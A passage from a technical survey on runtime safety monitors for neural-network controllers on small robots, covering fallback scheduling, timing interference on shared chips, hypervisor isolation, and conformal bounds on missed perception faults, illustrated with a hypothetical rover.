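With *L* = 20 ms and Δ*t* = 5 ms, the threshold for starting the computation is 30 ms of remaining time. The program may detect the crossing up to one interval late, when just over 25 ms remain. The computation then leaves more than 5 ms, enough to reach the next sample. If the new controller fails its check, the old one stays in control until the fallback condition applies.

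Malik tested CIPS in a simulation of one car following another. The time left, in seconds, is Φ = (√(16 + 16*h*) − 4)/8, where *h* is the gap minus 5.55 m, so a gap of 8.55 m leaves 0.5 s. Schedulers that reacted only to the current gap violated the safety limit in every setting. CIPS and a method that simulates the car's motion at every sample never violated it, and both kept the same minimum margin of 0.44 m. On a small Cortex-M0+ processor, a CIPS check took 2 µs, while simulating the car's motion took 121 µs.

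This saving is large in relative terms, but 121 µs is only 0.24% of the rover's control period. The saving would matter more for a faster control loop or a more complex vehicle. Both times are medians, not upper bounds. CIPS computed new controllers in only two of the settings, three times in one and eight times in the other, so the experiment hardly tested the handover between controllers.

The formula also assumes that the closing speed stays below √(16 + 16*h*). At this limit, the following car would have to reduce its closing speed at 8 m/s² to stay within it, but it can brake at only 6 m/s². Anyone reusing the formula would need to prove that the controller keeps the car away from this limit.

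The general safety proof assumes that the computation never takes longer than *L*, that samples arrive on time, and that the check of each new controller is correct. Engineers must also prove in advance that the fallback controller is safe from every state in which it may take over. The proof assumes instant switching, but switching takes 5 ms on the rover. The designer can allow for this by raising the fallback threshold from 50 to 55 ms, and must then prove the fallback controller safe for the slightly larger set of states.

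### Choosing the sampling interval

A monitor that samples too rarely may miss a rise in risk. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) divides risk into four levels: "safer", "safe", "unsafe" and "bad". The fallback controller takes over at "safe", so the system must never go from "safer" to "unsafe" between two samples. It must also never enter and leave "bad" between samples.

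This second requirement has three versions. The strictest allows at most one change of level between samples, another allows brief changes to a neighbouring level, and the weakest only rules out unnoticed visits to "bad". If any of these holds and the system can't skip "safe", engineers need to examine only one recovery, proving that the fallback controller always returns the system from "safe" to "safer" within a fixed number of samples, without entering "bad". The proof then applies to drives of any length.

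On the rover at 2 m/s, the margin *h* can shrink by 15 cm in 50 ms, so the warning zone must be at least that wide. Expressing the levels as remaining time makes the zone easier to size. Φ falls by at most 50 ms between samples, so the rover can't skip a 50 ms zone, whatever its speed. For example, the designer could make the rover slow down when between 55 and 105 ms remain.

Nigam and Talcott originally defined the levels for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing by multiples of its speed. These levels shrink towards nothing as the car slows down, which made recovery hard to prove. Nigam and Talcott solved this by counting very low speeds and very large distances as "safer".

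Their software searches for counterexamples. With a sampling interval of 0.1 s, it proved the weakest requirement for the pedestrian crossing within three minutes. For one car following another under a common safe-distance rule, it found an answer within the one-hour limit only when the car in front braked at no more than 2 m/s². With harder braking, at 5 or 8 m/s², it produced neither a proof nor a counterexample.

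Checking more often also reduces the waiting time. If the rover checked its rule every 10 ms, it could act at 0.85 m instead of 0.97 m. This would require five times as many checks, which is easy for the braking rule but impossible for a camera detector that takes 40 ms to run.

### Running a slow detector beside a fast rule

Bansal and colleagues' quantized camera detector takes 56 ms per image, so it can't keep up with a 50 ms control period. If the images waited in a queue, after one minute the scores would be more than six seconds out of date. Mandaokar and Rinner avoid this problem by always processing the newest radar frame and skipping any that arrive in the meantime.

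The rover's detector could process one image every 100 ms while the rule monitor still runs every 50 ms. Each score should carry the time the camera took the image, because using the time the computation finished would make old data look new. If processing never takes longer than 56 ms, the monitor reads each score when it is 100 ms old and again at 150 ms, then receives the next one.

Each score also needs an expiry time. Otherwise, a detector that crashed after reporting a normal image would appear to report normal images forever. The expiry time here could be 160 ms, after which the monitor treats the missing score as an alarm.

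If an anomaly begins just after an image, the detector takes the next image 100 ms later, the monitor reads its score after another 100 ms, and switching takes 5 ms. The total delay is 205 ms, and the rover needs 1.48 m. If the detector crashes instead, the monitor finds the expired score at the same moment, so the distance is the same. These figures hold only if other programs on the chip don't delay the detector or the monitor.

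The rover doesn't always have to stop when a score expires. CIPS gives each controller a maximum age as well as a remaining safe time. When a controller becomes too old, the scheduler requests a new one if enough safe time remains, and otherwise switches to the fallback. The rover could likewise wait for a new score while it is far from any obstacle. However, the remaining safe time accounts only for dangers the rule covers, so it wouldn't protect the rover from a staircase, which the rule doesn't cover.

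Some checks take much longer than a control period. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) combines a fast anomaly detector with a language model that assesses whether an anomaly is dangerous. The drone's planner prepares several escape routes that share the same first section. This section lasts as long as the language model may take to respond, so every route is still available when the response arrives. In practice, the drone slows down while it waits.

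The rover could do the same by limiting its speed to 1 m/s. With a 0.5 s decision followed by the usual 55 ms, it would need 0.98 m to stop, compared with 1.91 m if it continued at 2 m/s.

In 500 simulated flights, Sinha and colleagues' drone always reached the landing area the language model had chosen. A planner that prepared escape routes but ignored the waiting time succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that started planning only after the alarm succeeded in 15%.

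In the simulation, the researchers assumed that the language model would answer within 1.5 s. When they timed the components of a real drone, the fast detector's language model took 28 ms on the onboard computer, but GPT-4, running in the cloud, took 18.9 s on average to reason through an answer. Newer models may be faster, but a network connection has no firm upper limit on delay. The researchers suggest finding a limit by field testing, but this gives only the longest delay observed. A drone that relies on such a limit needs a default escape route in case an answer arrives too late.

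## Sharing one chip: isolation and measured overhead

On a small vehicle, the neural network, the detector and the rule monitor often run on the same chip and can slow each other down, so a busy network can delay the monitor that has to stop it. The time budget does not account for this, because it assumes that a rule check takes microseconds and a detector takes 40 ms, whatever else the computer is doing.

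### How one program delays another

Programs that share a chip compete first for processor time. In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026) ran a small neural network 1,000 times a second on a server. Each run took about a third of a millisecond. When four other busy programs shared the same processor core, the network missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. Linux normally divides a core's time roughly equally among busy programs, so the network presumably got about a fifth of each millisecond but needed a third. It fell further behind with every cycle, and its slowest answer took 10.7 s. Moving the network to a graphics processor (GPU) hardly helped, because the program that starts each GPU run still had to wait for the core.

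A GPU can also become the bottleneck. When Chen and colleagues ran 11 networks on one GPU, a network that usually finished within 36 µs took more than 2 ms in the slowest 1% of its runs. Merging the networks into larger programs eliminated the missed deadlines, but the fastest network then took 823 µs instead of 28 µs.

Caches and memory are less obvious causes of delay. A *cache* is a small, fast memory for recently used data. If a neural network fills a shared cache with its own data, the rule monitor has to fetch its data from the slower main memory. The processor cores and the GPU of a single-board computer usually share main memory too. *Ripple* (2026) reports that, in a test of such shared memory, GPU traffic raised the processor's average memory access time from 126 to 284 ns. A program that spends most of its time waiting for memory would take about twice as long, even with a core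 to itself.

Programs sharing a chip can slow each other down without changing their results, so accuracy tests don't reveal the delay. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran an image-recognition network on the CPU of a Jetson Orin Nano. Running other programs alongside it raised its average time from 14.5 to 104 ms, and 1% of runs took longer than 165 ms, but the outputs were identical. On the board's GPU, at least 99% of the network's runs took less than 11 ms.

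### Why the longest observed time is not a bound

Suppose engineers time a check 10,000 times and it never exceeds its deadline. Even if the runs are independent and the conditions never change, the true overrun rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, because 10,000 runs at that rate would include no overruns about 5% of the time. For the rover, which issues 20 commands a second, that rate would mean a late command about every three minutes.

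In practice, conditions change, and the test may not include the worst ones. In *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026) slowed a program on a Raspberry Pi 5 by a factor of 88 by running other programs that competed for memory. The programs that caused the greatest delay produced the least memory traffic. The delay depended on how their requests were distributed within the memory, so a stress test that only generates as much traffic as possible would miss the worst case.

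A network can also take longer per run when it runs less often. In Chen and colleagues' tests, one network took 89 µs when it ran 1,000 times a second but 228 µs at 400 times a second. Engineers who time a detector by running it repeatedly without a pause may therefore underestimate how long it will take in use.

To derive a worst-case execution time, engineers must find the slowest path through the code and assume the slowest possible hardware response at each step. This is manageable for a braking rule on a simple microcontroller. On a chip with shared memory, the bound also depends on what the other programs may do. Sullivan and colleagues calculate that the Raspberry Pi 5 can guarantee only about 1 GB/s of memory bandwidth, against a peak of 17.1 GB/s. A bound based on the guaranteed rate would be safe but very pessimistic for a program that moves a lot of data.

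Limiting the other programs' access to the cache and memory makes tighter bounds on execution time possible. *Multi-Objective Memory Bandwidth Regulation and Cache Partitioning for Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2025) treats each task's worst-case execution time as a function of its share of cache and memory bandwidth. If a designer later gives some of the monitor's share to the neural network, the monitor's old bound no longer applies.

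### Fixed priorities

The simplest remedy is to give the rule monitor a higher fixed priority than the network and the detector, so that it interrupts them whenever it needs to run. When Chen and colleagues gave their network a fixed real-time priority, it missed no deadlines alongside the same four busy programs, and its slowest run took 0.34 ms.

Fixed priorities also allow engineers to calculate how long a lower-priority program may take. If a detector needs at most *C* of processor time and the monitor interrupts it every *T*ₘ for at most *C*ₘ, the detector's longest response time *R* satisfies

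*R* = *C* + ⌈*R*/*T*ₘ⌉ *C*ₘ

where the brackets again mean "round up". Suppose the rover's detector needs 40 ms and the monitor needs 0.1 ms every 10 ms. Starting with *R* = 40 on the right-hand side gives 40.4 ms. Putting 40.4 back in gives 40.5 ms, and another round changes nothing. The monitor therefore delays the detector by at most 0.5 ms.

The formula assumes that *C* and *C*ₘ are true upper bounds and that the monitor can interrupt the detector immediately. It also covers only one core. A network on another core or on the GPU can slow both programs through the shared memory, regardless of their priorities.

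### Dividing the chip with a hypervisor

A *hypervisor* is software that runs beneath operating systems and lets several of them share one chip. For safety-critical systems, designers usually choose one that assigns each operating system its own cores, memory and devices at start-up and never changes the assignment. The neural network can then run under Linux and the rule monitor under a small real-time operating system, so the monitor keeps running if Linux crashes.

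Programs on separate cores can still slow each other down through the shared cache and memory. In *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems*, Martins and Pinto (2023) tested four hypervisors on a Zynq UltraScale+, a chip that combines four processor cores with an FPGA. When a program in one partition wrote to memory continuously, programs in another took up to 105% longer with three of the hypervisors and up to 125% longer with the fourth. A 105% increase would raise the run time of the rover's detector from 40 ms to 82 ms.

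*Cache colouring* reduces this effect by placing each partition's data in memory locations that map to a separate part of the cache. In one benchmark, it cut the slowdown from about 105% to 58%. The remaining delay came from deeper in the memory system. Colouring also leaves each partition with less cache, which slowed some programs by up to 20% even without interference.

Martins and Pinto also measured how long a timer signal takes to reach the program it should start. The signal took 0.2 µs without a hypervisor and between 0.84 and 9.4 µs on average with the hypervisors. Memory interference raised the hypervisor delays to between 7 and 86 µs. A delay of 86 µs is negligible for the rover, but it would be 4% of a 2 ms period. Reserving part of the cache for the hypervisor itself brought the fastest hypervisor's delay almost back to what it was without interference.

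Some chips have shared parts that the designer cannot partition. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) describes one such chip, the Jetson Orin, which has another cache besides the one that can be partitioned. In some tests on that board, partitioning made the slowdown worse.

Sullivan and colleagues propose a circuit that limits each core's access to individual sections of memory. In simulation, it kept the protected program's slowdown to at most 13% and added less than 0.5% to the chip's area. The circuit would have to be built into the chip, so it can't help on existing boards.

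### Separate hardware and late commands

A separate microcontroller avoids most of these problems because it shares no cache, memory or operating system with the neural network. *Look Mum, no VM Exits! (Almost)* (2017) notes that manufacturers still tended to put safety-critical and other functions on separate hardware, even though multi-core chips were widespread. On the rover, the microcontroller would read the distance and wheel sensors and drive the motors, and the single-board computer could only send it requests. The drawbacks are an extra component and a communication link that can fail.

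FPGA logic offers similar independence. The FPGA monitors that Baumeister and colleagues built respond within microseconds, and other programs cannot take computing time from them. They still need their own sensor inputs, because a circuit that reads from shared memory can be delayed just as a program can.

If the neural network is small enough, it can run on a microcontroller too. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) reports on-device run times of 10 to 40 µs, varying by at most 0.02 µs, for networks that balance a pole on a cart. These networks need about 1 KB of storage and less than 1 µJ per run. The rover's camera network is far too large for a microcontroller.

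Isolation protects the monitor, but the neural network can still be late, so the monitor should treat a missing or old command as a fault and hand control to the fallback controller. The monitor may also stop working, which is more serious because nothing would then hand over control. A *watchdog* covers this case. It is a timer that starts the fallback unless the monitor resets it in time.

*Physical AI* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which permission to act expires unless a supervisor renews it. The supervisor may renew it only after completing a check with valid data. Otherwise, a background routine could keep renewing the permission after the monitor had crashed. The device that carries out the commands also rejects renewals that are old or out of order.

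The time budget should include the expiry time. Suppose the rover's permission lasts 60 ms, slightly longer than its control period, and switching takes 5 ms. If the monitor crashes just after a renewal, the brakes act 65 ms later, so the rover needs 1.00 m to stop from 2 m/s instead of the 0.97 m calculated for a 55 ms delay.

### The Sant'Anna pendulum

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues combined several of these methods in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). They first tested the system on a *Furuta pendulum*, a pole that swings freely from the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The controller has to keep the pole upright by moving the arm.

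The CLARE hypervisor divides a Zynq UltraScale+ chip into two domains. The untrusted domain, with three cores and 2 GB of memory, runs the neural network under Linux. The safe domain, with one core and 256 MB, runs a real-time operating system. CLARE can also partition the cache and reserve memory bandwidth. Only the safe domain can read the sensors or drive the motor, so a faulty network can send bad commands but cannot apply them itself.

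The safe domain runs its tasks at fixed priorities. The safety monitor has the highest priority and runs every 2 ms, and the control task runs every 4 ms. The control task works as follows:

1. It measures the angles of the arm and the pole, which a circuit on the chip's FPGA samples 16,000 times a second.
2. It sends the state to the neural network in the Linux domain.
3. It computes the fallback controller's command.
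4. It reads the network's latest command.
5. It sends one of the two commands to the motor, as the safety monitor has decided.

The monitor uses a fixed ellipsoid, with the two angles and their speeds as the state **x**. The fallback takes over when **x**ᵀ**Px** reaches 1, and the network regains control only when that value falls below 0.1, which means the pendulum's deviations must shrink to about a third of their size at the ellipsoid's edge (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). The monitor also checks that the network's command is fresh, and the fallback takes over after a missed deadline in Linux.

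The researchers tested the ellipsoid by simulating the pendulum from many points on the ellipsoid's edge and varying the model's parameters by 5%. The fallback controller recovered every time, but the researchers note that such sampling is not an absolute guarantee.

The check took less than 0.2% of the monitor's 2 ms period. In 10,000 samples, computing **x**ᵀ**Px** took at most 0.38 µs and choosing the controller at most 3.12 µs. Sending the state to the neural network and getting a command back took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms. The network has only 769 parameters, so the longer times must come mostly from Linux, communication, and the software that runs the network.

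The longest round trip was 24 µs short of the 4 ms deadline, and 10,000 control periods last only 40 s, so a longer test might have included late commands. Late commands matter less with a supervisor, because the monitor detects them and the fallback controller runs on its own core.

In the main demonstration, someone pushed the pendulum while the network was in control. The network's response brought the pendulum towards instability, and the monitor switched to the fallback controller. The network resumed control once the pole was close to upright.

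The design leaves out the one-step-ahead prediction that a Simplex proof needs, so one bad command could in principle carry the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to outside the recoverable set. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they skipped the prediction because timing was tight and the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set. The problem never occurred in their experiments. The timing argument is not very convincing, because predicting four state values with a linear model takes about 20 multiplications, as many as computing **x**ᵀ**Px**. A more accurate nonlinear model would take longer, but the processor has a lot of time to spare.

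They also left adding an anomaly detector to future work. The pendulum hardly needs one because its sensors measure the whole state directly.

### The Sant'Anna rover

The second system was an AgileX Scout Mini, a commercial rover that drove along a 20 m corridor with two turns. It carried a camera and a *lidar*, which measures distances with laser pulses. The lidar delivered ten scans a second, so all the programs ran every 100 ms. The neural network set the rover's speed and turning rate from three lidar distances. The camera was used only to recognise a code at the end of the corridor.

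The safety monitor used only the lidar. It defined three zones around the rover, with speed limits of 1.5 m/s in the first and 1 m/s in the second. An obstacle in the third triggered a stop, and a person had to confirm before the network could drive again. The researchers chose the limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor, so unlike the braking rule, the zones have no proof.

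When the researchers commanded a speed close to the maximum of 3 m/s towards a wall, the rover stopped without a collision. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms period. They then doubled the network's speed commands, to a maximum of 2 m/s. The rover weaved along the corridor and the monitor slowed it several times, but it reached the end without a safety stop. The side zones were smaller than the front one to avoid needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. The researchers considered them sufficient for the network's normal limit of 1 m/s.

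Both rover domains ran Linux because the lidar and motors needed its drivers. More than 99% of message round trips between the domains took 10 µs or less, and all 3,000 measured runs of the safety program finished within 100 ms, including the wait for the network. These results are good for a slow control loop, but a worst-case bound is much harder to derive for Linux than for the pendulum's real-time operating system.

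The biggest drawback of isolation was that the neural network could no longer use some of the hardware. The safe domain took one core on the pendulum and two on the rover. The researchers also had to divide the Ethernet and USB ports between the domains, which complicated testing. They did not measure the additional power consumption.

### A neuromorphic prototype

In *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications*, Kaczmarek puts the network and the rule monitor on different chips. The network runs on a BrainChip Akida, a *neuromorphic* processor whose artificial neurons exchange short pulses called *spikes*. The chip does most of its work only when spikes occur, which saves energy. The network controls a simulated lunar rover and reports anomalies to a human operator.

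The rules run on a microcontroller. They include keeping speed below 0.5 m/s, motor current below 5 A and predicted time to collision above 2 s. If a proposed command would break a rule, the microcontroller replaces the command with a safe manoeuvre, usually a stop, and normally keeps control for at least two seconds to prevent rapid switching.

Checking the rules and overriding the command took a median of 0.35 ms, and 99% of checks finished within 0.48 ms. The network took a median of 1.2 ms and used 45 µJ per run, not counting the chip's idle power. From sensor to motor command, the whole system took a median of 1.7 ms, but the 99th percentile was 4.8 ms, more than twice the 2 ms control cycle, so about one command in a hundred was based on data at least that old. After an override, the simulated rover took a median of 0.35 s to reach a safe state, a thousand times as long as the check.

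Kaczmarek tested the system in 300 simulated missions that combined radiation faults, degraded sensors, poor communication and manipulated lidar data. It completed 92% of them, compared with 43% for a basic spiking network and 35% for a conventional recurrent network. This comparison doesn't show how much the rule monitor contributed, because the networks also differed. The more relevant result for safety is that the monitor handled every rule violation. Having no failures in 300 missions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1% under the same conditions.

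A companion study, *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* (Kaczmarek, 2026), measures the energy used by three layers that protect a spiking anomaly detector against manipulated inputs. Each row includes the layers above it.

| Configuration | Mean energy per run | Spike activity |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 48.2 µJ | 1.00 |
| Input layer: weighs several possible spike patterns | 51.4 µJ | 1.08 |
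| Neuron layer: makes a neuron harder to trigger just after it has fired | 49.8 µJ | 1.02 |
| Connection layer: slows learning where connection strengths fluctuate | 45.1 µJ | 0.94 |

The first layer adds 3.2 µJ, but the other two reduce the number of spikes, so the fully protected detector uses 6% less energy than the unprotected one. At 500 runs a second, the saving would be about 1.5 mW. An ordinary processor would probably not save this energy, because it carries out most of the same calculations whether or not a neuron fires. The layers are also part of the detector, so these figures don't measure the overhead of a rule monitor.

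### Few measurements of both together

Measurements of a rule monitor and an anomaly detector running together on small hardware are rare, probably because, as Dario and colleagues write, the research fields behind the two approaches have "largely evolved in isolation". Bloem, Maderbacher and colleagues (2026) combine them closely in *Formal Specifications with Data-Driven Signal Analysis*. A formal specification selects the relevant part of a voltage signal, and a learned detector checks whether that part's shape is normal. However, they apply this to testing circuit designs in simulation, which has no control deadline.

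*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) comes closer. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a learned model ranks possible actions by their predicted outcomes, and a separate model-based check can block unsafe ones. A complete decision takes a median of 590 ms, but the check takes only 14 ms and doesn't wait for the learned model. However, the learned model is not an anomaly detector in the usual sense.

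Other studies time a learned monitor by itself. The detector in *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-Signal Consistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) took at most 8.92 ms on a Jetson board. In *VLA-Corrector* (2026), a monitor for a robot arm needs 27 ms of computation but makes the controller wait only 0.008 ms, because it runs while the arm is moving. Its alarm still arrives 27 ms after the monitor starts.

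A designer who wants to combine the two devices therefore has to measure them on the actual board, first separately and then together, with the neural network under full load. The published figures below are a rough guide, and none is a proven bound.

| Study and component | Hardware | Control period | Added time | Memory or energy | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesti and colleagues, pendulum rule check | Zynq UltraScale+, one core | 2 ms | 3.5 µs | 256 MB reserved | Sum of two observed maxima |
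| Nesti and colleagues, round trip to the network | Zynq UltraScale+, both domains | 4 ms | 0.29 to 3.98 ms | 2 GB reserved for Linux | Observed minimum and maximum |
| Kaczmarek, rule check and override | Microcontroller | 2 ms | 0.35 ms; 0.48 ms | – | Median; 99th percentile |
| Kaczmarek, spiking network | Akida | 2 ms | 1.2 ms | 45 µJ | Median |
| Kaczmarek, three protective layers | Akida | – | About 0.1 ms | 3.1 µJ saved | Difference between means |
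| Jäger and colleagues, region check | Intel Core i7 | 50 ms | 0.028 ms; 4.13 ms | – | Mean; observed maximum |
| *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, model-based check | Jetson AGX Orin | – | 14 ms | – | Measured time |
| *VLA-Corrector*, learned monitor | Robot arm with a GPU | 100 ms | 27 ms of computation, 0.008 ms of waiting | – | Mean |

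## What can be guaranteed when the detector makes mistakes

An anomaly detector that always finishes on time can still be wrong. It may raise an alarm over a new carpet, or fail to raise one when the camera's estimate of the distance to an obstacle is inaccurate. Engineers can use a proof, a probability bound or test results to support a claim that the rover stays safe despite these errors, but these kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength.

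### Proofs, calibrated bounds and measured rates

| Type of claim | Example for the rover | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | With the braking rule active, the rover always stays 0.3 m from stationary obstacles | Brakes, delays and sensor errors stay within the model's limits |
| Calibrated bound | The detector misses at most 6% of large camera errors | New drives resemble the calibration drives |
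| Measured rate | The rover stopped in time in 297 of 300 tests | Operation resembles the tests |

A proof covers every behaviour the model allows, including behaviour that nobody has tested. A calibrated bound allows a known share of errors, but it doesn't require a model of how the camera fails. A measured rate describes past tests, so it needs an error margin. With three failures in 300 tests, the true failure rate could be about 2.6% even if conditions never change.

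A proof can also concern probabilities. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) uses a model of the probabilities of moving between states the monitor can't observe directly. The paper checks whether a learned monitor raises an alarm for every observation sequence that is too risky and for none that is safe. This check is exact, but only for that model and for sequences up to a chosen length.

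*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability in a Markov model with a range learned from simulated runs. The monitor then reports the highest risk that any values within the ranges allow. If the real system's probabilities lie within these ranges, the monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor with the same observations would. That condition is an empirical matter, so the reliability of the guarantee depends on the data used to learn the ranges.

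There is no proof that the rover is safe from hazards that only the detector can pick up, such as thick steam or a descending staircase, because nothing guarantees that the alarm will come in time.

If engineers have recorded enough examples of a hazard, they can use them to calibrate the detector and bound how often it misses that hazard. The usual calibration uses normal data and limits only false alarms. For a hazard that nobody has recorded, engineers have only the detector's measured success on other hazards.

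### A planner that keeps a fallback within reach

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, calibrate the detector to the size of error that the fallback can tolerate. Their method extends *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans several commands ahead, carries out the first one and then plans again. The designer chooses an error bound for the perception network's estimates, such as 0.1 m for the rover's distance. Any larger error counts as a *perception fault*. The method then works as follows:

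1. In every control period, the planner computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that start with the same command.
2. The fallback plan must keep the system safe and end in a *recovery set*, where the system can stay safe without the camera. It must achieve this for every disturbance in the model and every estimation error within the bound, using only sensors that don't depend on the network.
3. The system carries out the shared first command.
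4. If the detector raises an alarm in the next period, the system follows the rest of the fallback plan. Otherwise the planner starts again.

The rover's recovery set contains all states in which it stands still at least 0.3 m from the obstacle. The rover can reach this set by braking fully, so the planner only has to leave enough room to stop. With an error bound of 0.1 m, the rover can drive at 2 m/s until the estimated distance to the obstacle is 1.0 m, instead of 0.9 m with perfect estimates. A larger error bound makes normal driving more cautious, while a smaller one causes more takeovers because more estimates count as faults.

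Sinha and colleagues prove that the system then stays safe if a fallback plan exists at the start and the alarm comes no later than the first perception fault. An alarm at the first fault is early enough because the fallback plan dates from the previous period, when the estimate was still within the bound. They assume the detector's score is available immediately. The rover's detector takes 40 ms, so its planner would need extra margin for that delay.

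Two simulated drone flights show why the fallback should be planned in advance. In one, the drone was landing by camera when its position estimates became random. With the new planner, it broke off the landing and flew away, but with a controller that assumed the estimates were accurate, it crashed. In the other, the drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. It slowed down and kept a landing spot on the near side within reach until it could reach one on the far side. The drone came down on the road when a different controller planned the fallback only after the camera failed. Both flights used a perfect fault detector, so they tested the planner but not the calibration.

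### The bound on missed faults

To calibrate a real detector, engineers record runs in which they also know the true state. From each run with a perception fault, they keep only the anomaly score at the first fault, because neighbouring images in a run resemble each other. They then set the alarm threshold to a low value among these scores, so that most faults score above it. With 99 recorded faults and a tolerance δ of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

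For a new run in which a fault occurs, Sinha and colleagues give the bound

P(no alarm by the first fault) ≤ δ + 1/(*N* + 1) + TV(*P*, *P*′)

- δ is the share of misses that the designer accepts.
- 1/(*N* + 1) allows for the limited number *N* of recorded faults. With 99 faults it adds 1 percentage point.
- TV(*P*, *P*′) allows for distribution shift. *P* describes the true state, the estimate and the score at the first fault in the calibration runs, and *P*′ describes them in operation, for runs without an earlier alarm. The *total variation distance* TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *P*′ assign to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

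Without distribution shift, the bound in the example is 6%. Because a run has only one first fault, the bound covers the whole run, not just one image. Combined with the planner's proof, it means a run stays safe with probability at least 94%.

The bound holds however poor the detector is, but a poor detector causes more false alarms. If its scores were random, a threshold at the fifth-lowest of 99 scores would also reject about 95% of normal images.

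Engineers need at least 20 recorded faults to guarantee a total miss rate of 5% without the detector raising an alarm at every image, and at least 1,000 to guarantee 0.1%. On a rover that rarely misjudges distances, they would have to cause most of these faults deliberately, for example with steam or bright lamps.

Sinha and colleagues tested the bound on an aircraft taxiing in a flight simulator. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position from camera images. The detector was an autoencoder, and the fallback braked the aircraft to a stop. The test runs also included rain, snow and darkness. The aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the centre line, and an error of more than 1.3 m in position or 7 degrees in heading counted as a perception fault.

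The detector was calibrated on 100 runs and evaluated on 900 new ones. The miss rate stayed below the bound for every tolerance tested, and there were almost no false alarms for total tolerances down to 5%. With a tolerance of 10%, there were no observed safety violations. More than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended off the runway.

The calibration and test runs drew their weather from the same distribution, so the shift term was zero by design. The experiment therefore supports the calibration method but doesn't show how it would perform in kinds of weather that weren't recorded. The method also has no way to return control to the network after an alarm.

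### When live data differ from the calibration data

Distribution shift raises limits on false alarms in the same way. Suppose the rover's detector has a false-alarm limit of 1%, and 5% of normal images now show a new carpet. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions of normal images is at most 5%, so the limit rises to 6%.

Missed faults can be a bigger problem. Suppose all 99 recorded faults came from rain, but 30% of the faults in operation come from low sun, which the autoencoder reconstructs well. The bound on the miss rate then rises from 6% to 36%. If all the faults in operation come from low sun, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

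Sinha and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate a tight limit on the shift term without further assumptions. If the designer is willing to assume such a limit, *robust conformal* methods can allow for it by calibrating more strictly:

- If the total variation distance is at most ε, calibrating for α − ε keeps the true rate below α. To guarantee 1% with a shift of 0.5%, the designer calibrates for 0.5%. This is impossible if ε is larger than α.
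- If no type of input becomes more than ρ times as common, the rate grows at most ρ-fold, so the designer calibrates for α/ρ. To guarantee 0.1% with ρ = 3, the rover needs at least 2,999 calibration scores instead of 999.
- If the designer knows how the mixture of conditions has changed, the calibration scores can have different weights. Suppose 10% of the calibration images come from night drives, but half of the live images do. Each night score then counts five times and each day score 0.56 times.

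None of these corrections helps with conditions missing from the calibration data. If the data contain no images with low sun, for example, the ratio ρ is infinite and no weight can make up for the missing images.

Engineers can check the assumption about false alarms by comparing new scores from normal drives with the old ones. The assumption about misses is harder to check because it requires data from new faults, with the true distance for each.

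### Correcting the threshold from feedback

*Adaptive conformal* methods adjust the safety margin after every step according to how well it has worked, without assuming a limit on the shift. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to choose commands for a system whose behaviour may change.

In their method, a learned model predicts a safety value for each possible command. For the rover, this could be the distance left over after full braking. The controller may use only commands whose predicted value is at least *Q*, a margin based on past prediction errors. A setting δ determines how large *Q* is. With δ = 10%, for example, about 90% of past errors are no larger than *Q*. After each step, the standard method updates the setting:

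δ(new) = δ + γ(α − *e*)

Here *e* is 1 if the latest prediction error was larger than *Q* and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate, and γ sets how fast δ adjusts. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, a small error raises δ by 0.001 and a large one lowers it by 0.009, which widens the margin. The two effects balance only if one step in ten has a large error, so the long-run error rate equals α, however the data change.

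The standard update is the same for a near miss and a serious violation. Wu and colleagues replace *e* with *e*(1 + β*c*), where *c* is the violation's severity, from 0 (none) to 1 (worst), and β is a weight. With β = 5, the worst violation lowers δ by 0.059 instead of 0.009. In the long run, violations occur in at most a fraction α of steps, and their severity averaged over all steps is at most α/β, or 0.02 in this example.

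The researchers tested both versions on four simulated systems whose tasks encouraged the controller to break the safety rule. In one of them, a car in a valley, the cost-aware version with α = 10% reduced the share of steps with a violation from 5.98% to 1.53% and the average cost by almost 80%, but performed the task slightly less well. In another test, the system changed during the run, and the cost-aware version recovered after one violation, while the standard method had ten in the same period.

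A long-run average gives little protection at the beginning. With the settings above, the standard method's finite-time bound allows up to 0.1*T* + 10.9 violations in the first *T* steps, so all of the first 12 steps could be violations. On the rover, those steps take 0.6 s, during which it travels 1.2 m at 2 m/s. Over the first minute, or 1,200 steps, the bound allows up to 130 violations.

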